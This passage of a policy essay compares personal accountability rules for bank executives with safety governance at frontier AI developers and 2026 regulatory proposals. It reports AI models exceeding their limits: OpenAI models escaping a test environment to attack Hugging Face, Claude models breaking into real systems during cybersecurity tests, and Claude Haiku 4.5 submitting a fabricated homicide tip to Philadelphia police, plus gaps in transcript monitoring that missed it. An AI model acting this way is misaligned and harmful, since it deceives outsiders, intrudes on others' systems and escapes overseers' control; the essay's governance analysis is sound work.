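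A trial like this would have to leave out the largest banks, because there are too few of them and a government is unlikely to let one wait three years for a safeguard. Firms in group A might also start preparing early, which would make both tools look weaker than they are. The hardest part would be getting political support, because ministers want to act everywhere immediately after a scandal.

Britain could run a smaller version now by randomly choosing which medium-sized banks receive a culture review first. The results would show what reviews add to an accountability regime, but not what the regime itself achieves, because every British bank is already in it.

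## Safety officers at AI developers compared with bank senior managers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also put people in charge of safety, in posts somewhat similar to those of bank senior managers. But the developer writes the job description, picks the person and can abolish the post without outside approval.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

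Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most clearly defined post. In its first policy on catastrophic risk, in 2023, the company promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Such risks include biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage their developer's work.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Under it, the safety officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of non-compliance and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

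Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the safety officer approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about any plans that depend on it. If both must agree, the officer has a veto. However, Anthropic's policy does not specify how to resolve a disagreement between them or who appoints the officer. It also does not prevent the chief executive from replacing an officer who repeatedly refuses approval.

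The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors, normally receive the risk report after the decision. Both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway. This exception is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument, and its executives have the most reason to believe it. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes).

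Some checks apply to the officer too. Staff can report a breach to an executive who doesn't work for the officer, and a complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. The current policy doesn't name the holder. If Kaplan still has both jobs, he is judging the risks of research that he helps to direct. British banks separate their head of risk from the businesses that take the risks. Anthropic could reply that a senior scientist understands the models better than an outsider would and has enough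 authority to hold one back.

A bigger weakness is that the company can change the standard the officer applies. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose the changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A bank's senior manager can lobby for weaker rules but can't help to write them. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current one requires a pause only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

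### OpenAI's committee and its changing managers

OpenAI's main safety body is a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs and can advise the company to release the model, test it further or protect it better. Its advice then goes to OpenAI's leadership "for final decisions", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so the leadership can overrule the group. The leadership also appoints the group's members, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

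A bank's chief executive can overrule the head of risk, just as an AI developer's chief executive can overrule a safety officer. But at the bank, both would have to justify their conduct to a regulator if the decision turned out badly.

The head of preparedness was supposed to put the framework into practice. When OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, it described someone who would lead the framework's "technical strategy and execution", as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports. Three people have held the post since OpenAI set up the preparedness team in 2023:

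- Aleksander Madry, whom the company moved to work on AI reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*.
- Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who left the post in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* adds that OpenAI had by then brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group.
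- Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February 2026 and ran preparedness for about five months before moving to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both say that senior researchers now each take one area, such as cyberattacks or biological risk. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

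Jain had become interim head of safety systems in July, when Johannes Heidecke left after two years in that post. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

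There is a reasonable case for the change, because researchers who build a model can act on a warning faster than a separate team can. Having a separate team can also lead others to neglect risks. The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank found that an executive had treated dealing with money laundering as the risk team's job. But the arrangement improves accountability only if it is clear who has which job, and OpenAI has not published the researchers' names.

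OpenAI's decisions that summer show why it matters to name the person responsible for a decision. Its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because the model's cyber capabilities might have reached the level OpenAI calls critical. The decision may well have been right, but The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made it. At a bank, a supervisor could find the responsible executive in the bank's responsibilities map. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the roles may change again.

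Even insiders seem to see committees as responsible for safety at OpenAI. After the company dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in 2026, they wrote an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They were giving their side of a dispute about their dismissal, but they had worked there and presumably knew whom to write to.

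### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind also relies on committees. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability. Bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council then review and approve the plan. In April 2025 the company said that its co-founder Shane Legg led the first council, and that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and Helen King jointly chaired the second. Although the company had named these leaders publicly, the framework assigned responsibility to the councils as bodies. It also left open whether Google's chief executive could overrule them.

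Meta's 2025 framework left release decisions to senior leaders without naming them. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to give each major risk, such as weapons or loss of control, its own "risk owner". This is closer to how a British bank divides responsibilities, but xAI doesn't appear to have published the owners' names or explained what happens to an owner who fails.

### What the law requires

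GovAI describes company policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for the new AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This helps explain why those laws mostly require developers to have a governance system and describe it, rather than prescribing one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in assigning responsibility for risk. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to "defining clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks" of their models at every level of the organisation. The code suggests that a board committee oversee those risks, that the executives who run research or products be responsible for managing them, and that an executive who runs neither monitor how well they do so. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter,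 and Meta refused to sign.

The code puts no duties on individuals. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on these models. It can't fine the executive whom the developer made responsible for the risk. The code has something like the duty Australian law puts on a firm to appoint accountable persons, but no equivalent of the duties those persons owe to the regulators.

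OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it complies with the EU code and California's law, names no individual. It assigns responsibility under the EU code to a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", and responsibility under California's law to another group company, OpenAI OpCo LLC. The document is a summary, and the full EU version may name executives.

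The Irish board may have little control over what researchers in San Francisco train. British bank regulators deal with this problem by asking whether the parent company's executive also needs approval as a senior manager.

The framework mentions individual posts, including the head of preparedness, in its list of who may propose changes to it. OpenAI (2026) published theframework on 28 May, about two months before Scandinaro moved to other work. A British bank that reorganised in this way would have to update its responsibilities map.

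California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

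SB 53 doesn't require the developer to name a responsible officer, but it does protect individual safety staff. A developer can't retaliate against those who report a serious danger, and it must give them an anonymous way to do so. It must also tell its officers and directors about these reports at least every quarter. Directors would find it harder to claim, as the former UBS executives did, that they first heard of the problem from the press. But they would face no penalty under SB 53 for ignoring the reports.

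The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required AI developers to designate senior staff to be responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that replaced much of the text with language modelled on SB 53 and seem to have removed this requirement. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties for the developer of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's new AI office will be part of its Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks' chief executives to sign an annual cybersecurity statement.

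The federal government has not added a personal duty either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law, and OpenAI still treated SB 53 as binding in its May 2026 framework.

The powers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group come mainly from the companies' voluntary policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework to address them. Either company could therefore weaken its officer's or group's role without necessarily breaking the framework that the law requires it to follow.

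### Side by side

| | UK senior manager at a bank | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's head of safety and Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Regulator approves the person first | None | None |
| Written remit | Statement of responsibilities, filed with the regulator | Duties listed in a public policy that the company can change | Group's role in a public framework, now under revision |
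| Legal standard | Reasonable steps and conduct rules | No equivalent personal duty | No equivalent personal duty |
| Access for a regulator | Must deal openly with regulators | No personal duty to a safety regulator | No personal duty to a safety regulator |
| Pay at risk | Deferred bonus, malus and clawback | No published rule | No published rule |
| Removal | By the bank, or by the regulator through a ban | By the company | By the company |
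| Record for the next employer | Reference covering six years | None required | None required |

When Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI did not have to ask for a reference on how he had handled risk, and Anthropic did not have to give one. Nothing suggests that a reference would have been unfavourable. But a safety officer who had hidden a failed test at one developer could take the same job at another, and the new employer might never find out.

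Pay may matter more, because senior staff at AI developers often own shares in the company. Suppose, hypothetically, that an officer has $40 million in shares and that delaying a model by three months would cut the company's value by 2%. The delay would cost the officer $800,000. If the officer approves the release and it goes badly, the shares may fall too, but no published rule would cancel any of them, whereas a bank executive who skipped the tests on a new payments system would risk losing her deferred bonus.

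The comparison favours Anthropic in some respects. It publishes its risk reports and shows the full versions to hundreds of employees, whereas a bank's dealings with its supervisor are mostly confidential. Outsiders can therefore learn a fair amount about what Anthropic decided and why. The officer's joint approval of risk reports is also a more definite power than many bank executives have over a product. But if the reasoning behind a decision proves careless, only the company can take action against the officer.

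### When a bank uses a developer's model

Banks now use AI developers' models, and a British bank executive can be personally accountable for the results. Suppose a bank runs its insurance claims chatbot on a developer's model. In the three weeks after the developer updates the model, the chatbot wrongly tells 4,000 customers that their policies don't cover their claims, and they lose a total of £6 million.

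The FCA would start with the bank's chief operating officer, if her statement of responsibilities covers technology. It would ask whether she knew about the update, whether anyone tested the chatbot afterwards, and how soon she could have switched it off. The developer's good published test results would not be enough to defend her. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca for passing on a supplier's assurance without checking it properly. A competent executive would have asked whether the developer's tests included insurance claims, and would probably have run her own.

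Nobody at the developer would have to answer in the same way. Even its safety officer may have no responsibility for this kind of failure. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's framework covers severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Wrong answers about insurance are far less serious than either. The bank might recover some money under its contract, but from the developer, not from the person who approved the update.

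This leaves the executive who knows less about the model with the personal liability. She can't inspect how the developer trained it, and may not be able to find out what the update changed. This may still be fair, because the duty only requires reasonable steps, and one such step is not to use a system she can't check. But it is hard to know how much checking is enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

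British regulators have powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system, but the duties fall on the supplier, not its executives. If an AI developer's update broke the claims chatbots at ten banks, the FCA could question a senior manager at each bank about what they had tested, but it would have no senior manager at the developer to ask why the update was released.

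## Whether named accountability could bind the leaders of AI companies

An accountability regime for frontier AI developers would cover very few people. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If each named 15 executives, a regulator would track 75 people, whereas Britain's PRA tracks thousands. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the small number of firms makes frontier AI easier for the law to deal with than AI in general.

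The important decisions are fairly easy to identify too. Somebody decides to start a large training run, to release a model, or to let a model use the internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, reports that in April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A regulator could ask a named executive why the company took those steps in April and not in January.

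At present, an AI company can explain a failure without saying who was responsible for preventing it. Claude models broke into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment, its own reliance on a single layer of defence, and the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning. Its account was candid and may well be accurate, but it named no executive. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would stop developers from arguing in court that a model "acted on its own". A bank-style regime would do something similar for individuals, because regulators would ask who let the model reach those systems and what that person had checked.

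### A licence to lose and people to remove

A British bank needs permission to operate, so it can't ignore regulators who object to one of its executives. An American AI developer needs no licence to train or release a model, but the government has found other ways to stop releases. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. The government therefore has leverage, but nobody has published the criteria, so executives can't take reasonable steps to meet them.

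Congress could require AI companies to join a regulatory body, or to get government approval before each release, instead of requiring a licence. Ball prefers a voluntary scheme in which certified developers get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. A certifier could require developers to name accountable executives as a condition of certification. The legal protection would give developers something to lose, but a company that didn't value it could stay out.

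Bank regulators' power to remove people is harder to copy because founders control some AI companies. Bank regulators vet large shareholders as well as managers, whereas nobody vets the shareholders of an AI developer. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so if a regulator barred him from running its AI work, he could still choose the directors who appoint his successor. The closest American precedent is a modest one, Elon Musk's 2018 settlement of a securities fraud case, in which he paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years but stayed on as chief executive.

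A ban that worked on a founder would have to cover particular decisions, such as approving a release, whatever his title. The regulator might also need the power to hand his votes to a trustee. And the ban would have to follow him to any start-up he founded, even one too small for the rest of the regime to cover.

Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A president could therefore press an agency to remove an AI executive who had criticised him. Thomas would instead give most of the work to a private body supervised by an agency, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Only the body's own board could remove its members.

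Courts have been wary of both private and government regulators. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA, a private regulator, probably couldn't expel a firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, had reviewed the decision. The same year, the Supreme Court ruled that people whom the SEC wants to fine for securities fraud are entitled to a jury. AI executives facing fines might have the same right.

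### Reasonable steps, pay and jurisdiction

There is no agreed view of what would count as reasonable steps against the most serious risks. Khan points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to speed up their own development, and that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation never defines "severe risk". If competent people can't measure a risk, it would be hard to show that an executive handled it less well than a competent person would have.

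But many failures at AI developers are more ordinary. The break-ins happened in an outside company's test environment, where internet access had been left open by mistake. A regulator could ask, as it asked Carlos Abarca at TSB, whether anyone had checked the supplier's work or only accepted its word. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to verify before every cybersecurity evaluation that the model is sealed off, to tell the model what is off limits, and to watch it in real time. If other developers adopt these practices, an executive who skips them will struggle to claim she was competent.

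Deferred bonuses would have little effect on a founder with $8 billion in shares. A regulator could instead make founders put half the proceeds of any share sale into escrow for five years. A founder who sold $200 million of shares a year would have $500 million at risk after five years, but the rule would not affect a founder who never sold. The bank rules would suit other senior staff better, because some of their shares usually vest over several years and the company could cancel any that had not yet vested.

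Jurisdiction is simplest for the United States, where most of the leading developers' executives work. A British regulator could name someone at a local subsidiary, but it would struggle to reach the person in San Francisco who makes the decisions. Controlling access to the British market could give it some leverage. Thomas proposes barring American cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless the new body has certified it. Britain could adopt a similar rule and require developers to name a responsible executive before their models are certified.

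This doesn't work for models that anyone can download. Thomas would require the American company that deploys such a model to attest, under penalty, that it has not weakened the safeguards, but the people who trained the model would still not be accountable to anyone.

### The 2026 proposals

By July 2026 the heads of three leading developers had called for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares each plan with an existing body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded version of FINRA that would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Thomas, Google has also adopted the FINRA structure, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent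 helped develop a version that would report to the SEC.

Axios and Thomas describe these plans as ways to test models and control their release, and neither mentions duties for individual executives. Thomas adds that enforcement is the least developed part of the FINRA-style proposals. His own design does put duties on individuals, as does the August plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group.

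| Proposal | Named person | Consequence for that person |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Safety officers who sign off on required evaluations | Could need a licence, and presumably could lose it |
| ARI | Officer responsible for the developer's safety framework | None specified |
| Future of Life Institute | Nobody | None, because the company pays |
| Ball | Nobody | None, though the company could lose its certification |

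Under Thomas's plan, the safety officers of all the developers would form a committee that could raise new risks directly with the body's board. Officers would keep their licences when they changed jobs, which would help with the lack of references between AI developers. The plan's weakness is that an officer would sign for the evaluation while somebody else decided whether to release the model.

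ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes requiring each developer to meet minimum federal safety standards and name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. Penalties would fall on the developer. Naming an officer may still be useful, because ARI also wants a standing team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, and they could press the officer as British supervisors press senior bankers. But ARI doesn't specify how senior the officer must be, so a company could name a policy specialist who keeps the framework up to date but has no say over what the company releases.

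### Brokers' supervisors and signed accounts

Most of the plans modelled on FINRA seem to leave out the part of its system that most resembles the SMCR. Under FINRA's Rule 3110, a brokerage firm must put a registered supervisor, called a principal, in charge of each line of business. Principals normally have to pass an exam, and FINRA can fine, suspend or bar them. Federal law also lets the SEC penalise a supervisor who fails to reasonably supervise someone who breaks securities law. A supervisor has a defence if the firm had sound procedures, she followed them, and she had no reason to think others weren't following them.

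In one of the best-known cases, John Gutfreund, chief executive of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, learned in April 1991 that a trader had submitted a false bid in a government bond auction. He and his colleagues discussed telling the authorities but delayed until August, and they left the trader in his job. The SEC found that Gutfreund had failed to supervise the trader. He paid $100,000 and agreed never to run a brokerage firm again.

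The other American precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign every quarterly and annual report. They must certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important falsehood, and that they have recently evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison.

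The words "to their knowledge" leave some room for the ignorance defence. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud. But executives must also evaluate the company's controls, which at least forces them to look for problems. The Act also partly addresses the problem of equity wealth. If misconduct makes a company restate its accounts, the SEC can recover a year's bonuses and profits on share sales from both executives, and courts have allowed this even when the executives took no part in it.

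An AI version would work best if executives certified facts. They could confirm that the company ran every test its framework requires, that its risk report leaves out no failed test, and that someone has checked in the past 90 days which outside systems its models can reach. Certifying that a model is safe would be worth much less, because AI developers have no rules for safety comparable to the detailed ones accountants have for what counts as revenue.

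On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tim Bowley and Steve Kourabas present Australia's FAR as a useful model for corporate law across industries, in the United States and elsewhere. The firms it covers already make up almost a third of the value of Australia's 50 leading listed companies. Bowley and Kourabas contrast the FAR with Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon's proposal to appoint better-informed and more motivated directors, as private equity firms do. The FAR looks more promising than that proposal for a company whose founder picks the board, because its duties apply to whoever actually exercises senior authority.

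Named accountability would be a bigger change in the United States than it was in Australia, where a public regulator could already enforce directors' duty of care. American corporate law is mostly state law, which shareholders enforce by suing. Delaware lets companies shield directors, and to some extent officers, from paying damages for carelessness. Congress could plausibly create a public duty for the leaders of five AI developers, but extending one to every large American company would be much harder.

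### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the website did not contain a description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms.

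The notification email went to spam, and no detective saw it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the main dates, and Anthropic's own posts fill in the rest:

| Date | What happened | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and stops those tests | 5 |
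| 31 August | Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations | 44 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports on a search of about 481 million transcripts | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip and ends the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

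Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer deals with catastrophic risks, so this case probably fell outside that job. A statement of responsibilities for, say, the head of model evaluation could have covered it in five lines:

1. Approve in advance any automated test in which a model can reach systems belonging to other people.
2. Decide what the model may do there, and enforce the limits with software as well as instructions.
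3. Make sure that someone at the company knows within a day if the model sends anything to an outsider.
4. When one test goes wrong, suspend similar tests until someone has checked them.
5. Warn anyone the model may have misled or harmed within two days of finding out.

A competent person approving this test would probably have asked what the model would do if a random page contained a form. Software could have blocked most submissions, or the researchers could have used saved copies of the pages. Still, someone at Anthropic had clearly thought about possible harm and written a list of prohibitions. Leaving forms off that list looks careless mainly in hindsight, and a regulator might not call it unreasonable. Some obvious precautions would have failed anyway. Blocking government web addresses, for instance, would have missed this site, whose address ends in ".com".

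The monitoring is harder to defend. Anthropic acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. If the sample was one in 20 (the real figure isn't public), the reviews had a 95% chance of missing a single false tip. An alert each time a form was submitted would have caught it the same night.

From 23 July the executive would have known that other tests had gone badly wrong. Anthropic reported that it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. Reviewing those first was sensible, since models had broken into real systems. But pausing a test on random websites would have caused little disruption, and the company did not end this test until four weeks after 31 August, by which time it had publicly identified evaluations as a gap in its monitoring.

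She could reply that she had relied on the search of 481 million transcripts, which covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found nothing else as serious as the break-ins. It is unclear whether the transcript with the tip was among those searched. The regulator would ask whether she knew what the search was designed to find, because a search for break-ins could easily miss a polite, false message to the police.

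Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Earlier detection might have prevented the August submissions.

Anthropic took nine days after finding the tip to tell the police. It says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but it didn't need a complete review to send a two-line email asking them to ignore the tip sent on 18 July. The delay would have mattered if a detective had been following up the tip. Gutfreund's case was far more serious, because his delay was much longer and concerned deliberate fraud, but in both cases it is reasonable to expect an executive to pass on a warning promptly.

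A fine would probably be excessive, given how little harm the tip did. A supervisor could have done more good by giving the named executive a deadline to set up the alerts. The police had no such person to address, so in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) they call on "technology companies" to take all appropriate steps. Anthropic, for its part, attributes most of the incidents to the model's "persistence". It did turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, which is more than many supervisors would have demanded.

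The 2026 proposals might have missed this case. ARI's standards apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may fall below that. Thomas's safety officers would sign off on required evaluations, but a test on random web pages may not be required. Ball argues that the law should regulate frontier firms, including all their models and internal practices, instead of individual models. That seems right for named accountability, because the head of evaluation should answer for what her tests do to other people, whatever the model's size.

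### Scapegoats, concealment and unknown risks

Companies might use a regime like this to shift blame onto their safety officers. Thomas's licensed officers would be especially exposed, since a chief executive could release a model against their advice and later point to their signatures. Britain addresses this problem by giving each responsibility to the most senior person in charge of the area. At an AI developer, whoever decides to train or release a model should therefore be accountable for that decision, and the safety officer only for the quality and honesty of the advice. A chief executive who overrules the officer should have to sign a note explaining why.

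Concealment is a more serious worry. Executives who could be punished for what turns up in their logs have a reason not to search them. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about the Philadelphia tip until the company reported it. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. A regime for individuals could adopt the same rule and treat failure to look for problems as a breach. That would weaken the incentive to hide them without removing it, because a truthful disclosure can still lead an investigator to the carelessness that caused the problem. ARI's examiners and protection for whistleblowers would help counter the remaining incentive.

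Personal liability could also delay useful systems, such as a model that helps doctors catch infections earlier, just as it might lead a bank executive to refuse sound software. A regulator could limit such delays by keeping the list of responsibilities short and considering the harm caused by delay when it judges what was reasonable. AI companies are also competing to release systems first, and for now that pressure is probably much stronger than any fear of a regulator.

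Finally, nobody can take reasonable steps against a danger that no one has thought of. The reasonable steps test allows for this, so named accountability would do most to prevent ordinary carelessness and least to prevent new kinds of catastrophe, which are the main reason people want to regulate frontier AI.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer pay for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, however careful it had been. That would give companies a reason to search for unknown dangers, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any of them could pay.

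The power to stop a model before a disaster on that scale matters more than a ban or a lawsuit afterward, when neither is much use. ARI would let senior officials immediately halt a model's development or release. The halt would last 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. With so little time, it would help if the officials already knew which executive could shut the model down, and if that executive had a personal duty to tell them the truth about it.
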